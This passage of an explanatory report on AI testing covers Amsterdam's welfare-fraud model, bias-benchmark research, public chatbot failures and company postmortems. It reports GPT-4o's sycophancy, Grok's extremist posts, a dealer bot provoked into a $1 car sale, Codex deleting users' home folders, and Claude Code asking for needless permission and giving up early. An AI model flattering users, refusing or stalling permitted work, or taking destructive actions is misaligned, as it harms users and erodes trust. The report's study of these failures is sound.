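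The city would have needed about 6,000 applications, or about a year at the pilot's pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing because the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Judging by these numbers, it couldn't be sure the model was discriminating against women either.

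The city's public description of the model doesn't mention any of this. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and selects cases better than staff. Both claims match the tests before the pilot, but the pilot contradicted the second. The entry dates the pilot to April to July, whereas Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August.

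### Was the city right to stop?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. De Zwart thought the project was wrong from the start, because he doesn't think it's legitimate to judge what citizens will do by their past behaviour. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

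Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. The pilot can't show whether the model was more or less biased than the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, it fully replaced their screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications, although the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application as well. But a replacement that leads to more investigations without finding problems more reliably is hard to defend, even if it is no more biased than the staff.

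### Short bias tests and realistic tasks

Smart Check's early tests at least covered the decision the city would make, using real applications. Tests for bias in language models are often much further from real use. A typical one gives the model a few words, such as "nurse is", and measures whether it is more likely to produce a male or a female word next.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether such a test predicts bias in longer writing. They used 40 occupations and calculated three scores from the probabilities of male and female words. Suppose a model gives male words a probability of 80% after "carpenter is" and 20% after "nurse is", with female words making up the rest:

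- Neutrality is the average size of the gap between male and female words, here 0.6.
- Skew is the average gap with its direction, so the two occupations cancel out and the score is 0.
- Stereotype measures how far the model favours the gender that is more common in each job, here 0.6.

The researchers then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English, all about the same occupations. They calculated the same scores from the characters' genders.

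Across seven models, the rank correlation between the short test and the realistic tasks averaged 0.12, with individual values from −0.39 to 0.57 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). The short test failed to identify the least biased model on the realistic task in all nine comparisons, while random guessing would have been right about once.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models, such as Llama 2, are also old. But results on the realistic tasks barely correlated with one another either, averaging between 0.04 and 0.18. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may therefore still write biased English exercises.

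Later work mostly supports the doubts about short tests. Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) found in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* that multiple-choice bias tests of speech-processing models didn't reliably predict bias in the models' longer answers. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* that widely used bias tests can rank the same models differently. According to *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), tests built from templates make it hard to tell whether a model merely knows about a stereotype or acts on it.

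Longer conversations can bring out bias too. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) reports bias ratios of 3% to 13% for three small open models on single questions, and of 41% to 49% over dialogues of up to five turns. The second range is cumulative, so some of the increase comes from giving each model more chances to produce a biased reply.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes a hiring test in which models assessed pairs of candidates who differed only in signs of race or gender. The models were told not to discriminate, and in a simple version of the test, the four models compared showed little bias. When the test included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by as much as 12 percentage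 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasons sounded neutral, so reading them wouldn't have exposed the bias.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference for women in five models that assessed Japanese-style résumés, and instructing the models to be fair didn't remove it. But models can favor men in other decisions. In Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues' *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), models often advised women to ask for substantially lower salaries than men. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons within groups based on sex, ethnicity or migrant status.

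The same study found almost no bias in a standard knowledge test, where only two of 720 comparisons remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. However, the two tasks differ in more than realism. In the knowledge test, the researchers told the model that it was itself a woman or a migrant, whereas in the salary task the woman or migrant was the user.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, avoided that problem by giving models the same candidates for several tasks. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same and changing only the signs of gender and ethnicity. They gave every version to five models in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert.

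| Task | Difference between male and female versions |
|---|---|
| Estimate a salary | Average 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men, for every model in both roles |
| Recommend jobs | Slightly more management jobs for men |
| Write a short assessment | More words about warmth for women and fewer about agency, such as "decisive" |

A team that checked only the job lists would have found little wrong, even though the models consistently valued women's work less. Some of these differences came from wording the researchers had added, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, male names, titles and pronouns still led to a higher salary in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role.

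The best evidence for artificial tests comes from Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They asked models to classify sentences that differed only in the name of the politician, company or country. In one invented sentence, a promised plan collapses when partners try to verify its funding, so the right label is "not credible" whichever country is named. For Llama 3 70B, bias scores from invented sentences correlated with scores from real text, such as news and social media posts, at 0.88 to 0.98.

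That result is compatible with the one from Lum and colleagues. The invented sentences required the same classification as the real ones, whereas the short gender test replaced the writing task with a different one. Artificial text may therefore be good enough if the model makes the same decision as in production. The two studies also made different comparisons, and a test can correctly show which politicians a model favours without showing which of several models is the least biased.

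Short tests can also reveal bias that other short tests miss. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) used a word-association test from psychology and found stereotypes in models that looked unbiased on existing benchmarks.

### Users who provoke a failure

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users provoked it into posting racist messages. The company said it had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this one. In December 2023, visitors to a California Chevrolet dealer's website found that they could get its chatbot to agree to almost anything, including the $1 car sale. The visitors were looking for something funny to share, and a tester playing a typical car buyer would never have tried to get that.

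On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update had introduced "deprecated code" (code it no longer intended to use), which made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. The code was live for 16 hours, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

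xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. But Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact before that explanation came out, pointed to a change in Grok's public instructions a few days earlier. They now told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She thought that its training and the material it drew on had probably contributed too. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. These accounts can all be partly true, because a chatbot's reply depends on its training, its instructions and the text it is given.

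If xAI is right about the code, testing the language model alone could not have caught the fault. xAI would have had to test the whole product after the update, with extremist posts among the inputs. An update can also make a model behave badly with users who aren't trying to provoke it, as when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

### Why a fixed list of hostile prompts goes stale

Teams often keep a list of prompts that have produced bad outputs and run it before each release. As with the retailer's own test messages, fixing the failures raises the pass rate even if the product is no safer against new prompts. If the list is public, its prompts may also end up in a model's training data.

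People who attack a chatbot adapt to its replies and share what works. Suppose a chatbot fails on one in 10,000 hostile messages. If the team tests it on 1,000 of them before release, it will probably pass every test. If 1,000 people then make 50 varied attempts each after release, there is a 99% chance that at least one person succeeds. Once that person posts the message online, thousands of others can copy it, and the chatbot may fail nearly every time they do, which raises its failure rate in production above one in 10,000.

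A test can adapt in a similar way. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a simulated user adapts to each reply over five turns, and a grader judges the last answer. The method tests for political opinions and excessive agreement, not offensive posts, but it doesn't rely on fixed wording that a model could have learned to recognize. The simulated user is still limited to what its own model generates, and thousands of real people will think of more things to try.

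Old lists are still useful as regression tests for faults that the team has already fixed.

### What bias tests before release can establish

Amsterdam's first test exposed the model's bias before the model affected anyone's application. It also gave the city its first measurement of bias in its own caseworkers. Passing a test supports only a narrow claim, for example that two groups had nearly equal false positive shares on a particular set of applications.

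Measurements also can't show whether a difference is justified. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, gives the example of an algorithm that selects more men than women for a job. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she explains that the numbers show the size of the gap, but not whether there is a good reason for it or which applicants to compare. The institute therefore advises organizations to include a lawyer and an expert in the field as well as a data scientist.

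A repair is best tested on data that wasn't used to make it. Karvonen and Marks used invented scenarios to find patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, then neutralized those patterns. When they tested the result on real résumés with the added company details, the gap in interview rates fell to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case. Amsterdam could have similarly tested its reweighted model on a later batch of applications that specialists re-examined without consequences for the applicants.

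## How did faults pass every check at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Companies seldom explain publicly how a fault got past their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so, and three of their accounts are detailed enough to retrace what happened. They cover an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, server bugs that made Claude's answers worse, and three separate changes by Anthropic that weakened its coding assistant.

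### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential.

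The update combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change probably mattered most. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

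An example with invented scores shows how two changes that are harmless alone can do this together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 8. Feedback starts at 20% of the total score, and two changes each add 15 percentage points. The frank answer still scores higher after either change alone (6.95 to 6.7), but the flattering one scores higher after both (7 to 6.5).

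OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release. Its offline evaluations of personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). An independent developer, Tim Duffy, had also published one by the time OpenAI withdrew the update, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went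 wrong*.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. A flattering model can do well on all three. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured convincing sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. The ratings also reflected first impressions. OpenAI admitted in its earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

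OpenAI then chose to release on the strength of good numbers, despite a few testers' unease. OpenAI maintains that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had found the fault, and the failure was the decision to release.

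Vocal users complained right away, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The sycophancy lasted longer than those five days. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. In March, he and other company leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI didn't replace the default model with a less validating one, GPT-5, until August.

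Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to have volunteers try some updates early.

### Claude's server bugs of August and September 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes Anthropic's first case, which involved three bugs in the software that runs Claude on different kinds of chip. The case didn't involve retraining a model. Anthropic uses chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to give every user the same quality on all of them.

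| Bug | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong characters in the output | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

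The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers accidentally sent many more requests there. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong place. That share can be much higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many. If every message had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong place. In practice, later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

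The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

A workaround hid the third bug for months. To choose the next token, the software first finds the most probable ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished when the temperature was zero, because steps of the calculation that used different precision ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. This exposed a separate fault in the fast method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.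 The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers, and a release to a small group first. It says these didn't reveal the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still end in a pass, and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Suppose, with invented pass rates, that a model passes 80% of tasks on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, while a run of 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even if 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the fall would be 3.2 points, which a team could still attribute to chance.

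More tasks would not help if the test requests bypass the faulty part. A benchmark sent straight to a correctly configured server can't reveal a routing error. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout to its own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September, six weeks after the bug appeared. The rollout to Amazon's service was still under way when the company published its report. Anthropic also added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that can better distinguish a working system from a broken one.

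### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline, this time in the software around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes.

The first was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company told users about the change inside the product. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April it restored the higher default. The tests had correctly shown that intelligence would fall, but Anthropic misjudged how much its customers would mind.

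The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a recently processed conversation in a temporary cache, so they don't have to process it all again for the next message. The cached copy is lost after an hour without activity. To reduce the processing needed when a user returned after an hour or more, engineers decided to remove old reasoning once, at that point. From 26 March, the software removed it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working but increasingly lost the reasons for its edits, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

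The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It lay in the interaction between Claude Code, the service it calls and the model's reasoning feature, so each part could look correct separately. To expose it, a tester would also have had to take the unusual steps of leaving a session idle for an hour, or simulating the wait, and then continuing for at least two turns. Deleting the old reasoning was the intended behaviour on the first turn after the break, so a test that stopped there would have passed.

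Staff were unlikely to come across the bug by accident. An internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. The newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

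The third change was a system prompt instruction released on 16 April with Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

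One bad result among many evaluations could be due to chance, but that is less likely when two models show the same drop. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks were in the one that showed the drop. A small suite could easily miss an effect of this size. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, a team needs about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67%. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces that number, but the tasks still have to test whatever the instruction harms.

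Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more staff use the exact version that customers get. Using the public version would have helped only partly with the deletion bug, because the display change hid the bug there too. The company also plans longer trial periods and staged releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

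### Why each check missed the fault

The table sorts the missed checks by the most likely reason.

| Case | Check | Main reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Offline evaluations | Quantity not measured: no test for sycophancy |
| GPT-4o | A/B test | Quantity not measured: it tracked approval and use |
| GPT-4o | Expert testers | Signal overruled |
| Claude servers | Benchmarks | Too few affected requests, and tests too noisy |
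| Claude servers | Spot checks and small first release | Probably too few affected users |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Internal evaluations | Signal overruled: a small loss seemed acceptable |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Code reviews and automated tests | Too few affected users: only sessions resumed after an hour |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Use by staff | Internal version different from the public one |
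| Claude Code, length limit | First set of evaluations | Quantity not measured: the loss appeared only in a broader set |

These reasons call for different remedies. More test runs would have helped with some of the server bugs, but OpenAI's existing tests didn't measure sycophancy, so repeating them would not have helped. When managers overrule a signal, the remedy is to change who can stop a release. It is somewhat harsh to call the lower effort setting an overruled signal, because every product team accepts some loss of quality for speed.

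### Complaints as a detection signal

User complaints exposed all three problems, though at very different speeds. OpenAI recognized the problem about two days after giving everyone the sycophantic model, while Anthropic took weeks to recognize its server bugs. The share of affected users matters because a small rise in complaints is hard to notice. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and people complain after 1% of normal ones and 5% of degraded ones. If 0.8% of conversations are degraded, complaints rise from 10,000 to 10,320, which looks like an ordinary busy day. If 16% are degraded, they rise to 16,400.

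Even a visible rise in complaints doesn't identify the cause. Complaints about Claude spiked on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Users are even less able to identify a cause if they don't know anything has changed. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

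The best-documented complaint about Claude Code came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD. She analysed 6,852 session files with nearly 235,000 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, her count of incidents of Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. She linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the update changed only the display and advised people who wanted more thinking to raise the effort setting.

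Laurenzo was partly right. Two of the faults Anthropic later confirmed reduced or deleted reasoning, though hiding the reasoning was apparently harmless. Anthropic's explanation doesn't account for a decline in February, because the first change it admits came on 4 March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also concludes that the symptoms she reported fit the three causes, although Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim she made.

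Anthropic's early replies implied that nothing was wrong, which annoyed customers, some of whom said they felt "gaslit" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Many suspected that the company was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, though it made two of the three changes partly to reduce waiting time or processing. Outsiders' estimates of the damage varied widely. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure covers defects, security problems and task completion, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 3%, which concerns one instruction on one evaluation.

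Several small faults can together cause many complaints. In autumn 2025 users said that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, was getting worse, although the company's product measurements showed no obvious decline. OpenAI assigned engineers to investigate full time, moved all its staff to the public setup and improved the tool for sending feedback. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports several smaller causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeated summarizing of long conversations lowered accuracy. A bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions also made the model switch languages in the middle of a reply, much as Claude had.

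That investigation missed at least one bug. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer named Fitch, traces it to a version released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The bug could change the settings that Codex passed to other programs, but it gave no obvious error message and appeared only in the released version on certain computers. Fitch reported it in January 2026 with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI then fixed it.

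When a fault is as obvious as missing files, a handful of reports can be enough to identify it, without a comparison of thousands of sessions. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described an investigation into reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions happened most often when people gave Codex full access without its usual protections. The model tried to use a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

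### What published accounts leave out

The companies' own accounts are the best source for how these faults happened, because outsiders can't see the test results or the internal versions. OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted embarrassing details, including warnings they had disregarded. But they chose which events to explain, usually after public pressure. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted in LeadDev, noted that Anthropic's 2026 account came about seven weeks after the first change and only days after the last fix.

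The accounts also don't show how well the tests work overall, because they don't count the faults that tests stopped. A company could publish three postmortems whether its tests caught 97 faults out of 100 or none out of three. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one AI agent system, found that 4,286 tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the system's silent failures, and that the best detector was a person looking at the product as a user. The study has the same limitation because its sample, as it acknowledges, consists of faults the tests had missed.

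The faults that companies find are also a biased sample. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that they tend to be the ones that ordinary monitoring checks for, such as crashes. Companies also record far more incidents than the well-known public accounts describe. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents in systems that serve language models. OpenAI has begun to disclose some problems more regularly. In September 2026, it announced a framework for reporting unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

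Outsiders can sometimes detect a change without the company's help. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten providers. They asked each service for one token and the probabilities of the leading candidates. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over several. The method flagged 36 likely changes at six of the providers. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service every hour costs about 14 cents a year.

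A change in these probabilities may be an improvement, a fault or a harmless switch of hardware, and the method doesn't show which. It also works only on services that return the probabilities. Of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter, 23% did. The method would have missed Claude Code's deletion bug, which didn't change the model and appeared only after a user had been away for an hour.

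## Why do test suites leave out so much of what users do?

OpenAI and Anthropic can spend far more on testing than most of the companies that build products on their models. At smaller companies, developers often test between other jobs and may judge a new version by reading a handful of replies.

### How product teams test

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 27 companies with AI products whether they were confident, after each model update or prompt change, that the new version was better. Seventeen (63%) had low confidence, two had none and seven had high confidence. Seven companies (26%) had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Nine relied entirely on a few "golden samples" inspected by hand, and only three had a structured test set with automatic scoring. At 19 companies (70%), developers did the testing as a side task. Three others relied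 on users to report problems after release.

The sample was small, with 27 of 50 invited companies, all of which had ties to a startup accelerator. Eight of the 27 hadn't got beyond an internal pilot. Even if the 27 were a random sample of such startups, the true share with low confidence could be between about 44% and 78%. Lu and colleagues were also presenting their own method for building evaluations, which gave them a reason to stress the gap.

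Other studies had similar findings in more established settings. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or in a pilot. Fifteen had no set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. In a separate survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered the question said humans checked the outputs.

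*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 87.3% had conventional tests, but only 49.7% had any evaluation, benchmark or similar test of the agent's behaviour. Only eight projects (5.1%) tested the agent with hostile prompts. These figures count projects that have such tests, regardless of the tests' quality.

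*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly existing tests in ten popular agent systems check the code that handles the model's output. This code might, for example, read the model's request to use a tool and then run the tool. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. They caught 34% of the small faults that the researchers planted in it. Coverage was generally lowest where the model's output could take many forms that are hard to list in advance.

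This is ordinary code, so the difficulty of judging free text can't fully explain the gaps. One system, Kimi Code, had tests for 93% of these lines, while another, RD-Agent, had tests for 5%. Xiong and colleagues also generated new tests, which found 88 previously unknown bugs.

### Judging a prompt by a few outputs

In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who worked on products such as medical documentation, legal research and voice assistants for cars. Twelve said they started with "vibe checks", trying the product informally to see whether the replies felt right. Some tested only the "happy path", where the user does what the designers expected. Thirteen had tried automatic tests, but only three were using a language model as a grader.

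Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models, because they catch qualities that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But testers can learn little from a few replies about how often a fault occurs.

In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 researchers, ten of them PhD students, how they judge prompts for open-ended tasks. Product teams may work differently. Participants mostly read outputs directly, often five to ten, to "get a feel" for what the model would do. They knew a single output could be misleading, but found long lists of text overwhelming. One participant had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand.

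If ten replies to a prompt are all good, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three. Comparing two prompts on ten replies each is also unreliable. If one prompt succeeds 70% of the time and the other 80%, the worse prompt will do at least as well as the better one in about 40% of such comparisons.

### The cost of coverage

Suppose the retailer tests its bot properly. It lists 50 intents, which are things a customer might want, such as returning a gift. It writes ten wordings for each intent, plans five paths the conversation could take, and runs every combination five times. The table shows how the work grows if a person needs two minutes to judge each conversation.

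| What the suite covers | Conversations | Time to judge them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 intents | 50 | under 2 hours |
| 10 wordings of each | 500 | 17 hours |
| 5 conversation paths for each wording | 2,500 | 83 hours |
| 5 runs of each path | 12,500 | 417 hours |

The last row amounts to more than ten weeks of full-time work, which the retailer would have to repeat for every release. A second language would double the work. For the same 50 intents, the retailer's original 300 tests allow six wordings of each, with each test limited to a single message and run once. The easiest way to save money is to leave out longer conversations and repeated runs, where many of the failures occur.

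A grader could judge the conversations instead, but if it wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, people will still have to read up to 125 false alarms. They will also need to check some of the conversations it passed.

The retailer doesn't have to test every combination. If the ten wordings are styles, such as terse or misspelled, 500 well-chosen conversations can cover every pair of intent and style, intent and path, and style and path. Five runs of each would take 83 hours to judge instead of 417. This smaller suite could miss a fault that appears only when a particular intent, style and path occur together, such as a misspelled gift return in which the customer changes her mind.

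Test cases also need correct answers, and these can be hard to obtain. Pan and colleagues describe teams in regulated fields that spent months collecting and labelling data because no public data existed. One company gave each client its own tools and local dialogue, so a standard test set wasn't feasible. With an AI agent for insurance, it might not be clear whether an answer was right until a claim led to a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

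### Scores that don't show what to fix

More tests help only if the team can act on the results. Van der Maden and colleagues use the term "results-actionability gap" for having evaluation results but not knowing what to change. Seventeen of the 19 people they interviewed described some form of this problem. The participants came partly from the researchers' professional networks and described their own work, so 17 of 19 is not an estimate for the whole industry.

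Some feedback is too vague to act on. A young Black woman told one team that its chatbot sounded patronizing, which the developers hadn't noticed. They accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the whole flow of the conversation.

A precise score can be just as unhelpful. One interviewee asked what her team would do if its chatbot scored 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well the source documents supported its answers. The best answer she got was that they would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

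If the retailer's bot scores badly on gift returns, the search may have found the wrong policy, the prompt may be making the answers too short, or the model may have misread the request. Suppose there are six settings to check, each with two options. Running the 300 tests on all 64 combinations would take 19,200 conversations. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, which would take 2,100 conversations, including 300 for the original version. But this can miss a fault that appears only when two settings interact.

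A team that can't use the scores it already has gains little from collecting more, which may be one reason why suites stay small.

### Unstable results and release deadlines

In the survey by Lu and colleagues, the most common technical complaint was unstable output, which 16 of the 27 companies mentioned. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described a model that worked "two times in five".

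Tests that pass on some runs and fail on others make a large suite hard to use as a release check. Suppose each of the retailer's 300 tests passes 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they all pass in one run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rule that every test must pass would nearly always block the release, even if nothing had got worse. The engineers could set a minimum pass rate for each test over several runs, but they would then have to run the suite several times for each release. Deleting the unstable tests is less work, but it leaves a suite that covers only what the bot already does reliably.

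The evidence on release deadlines is thinner and comes mostly from individual accounts. One interviewee told van der Maden and colleagues that when testers report a problem late in development without offering a solution, the usual response is "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." Another said some teams launch without evaluating the product at all. These accounts are believable, but they don't show how often deadlines cut testing short.

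### Privacy limits on real conversations

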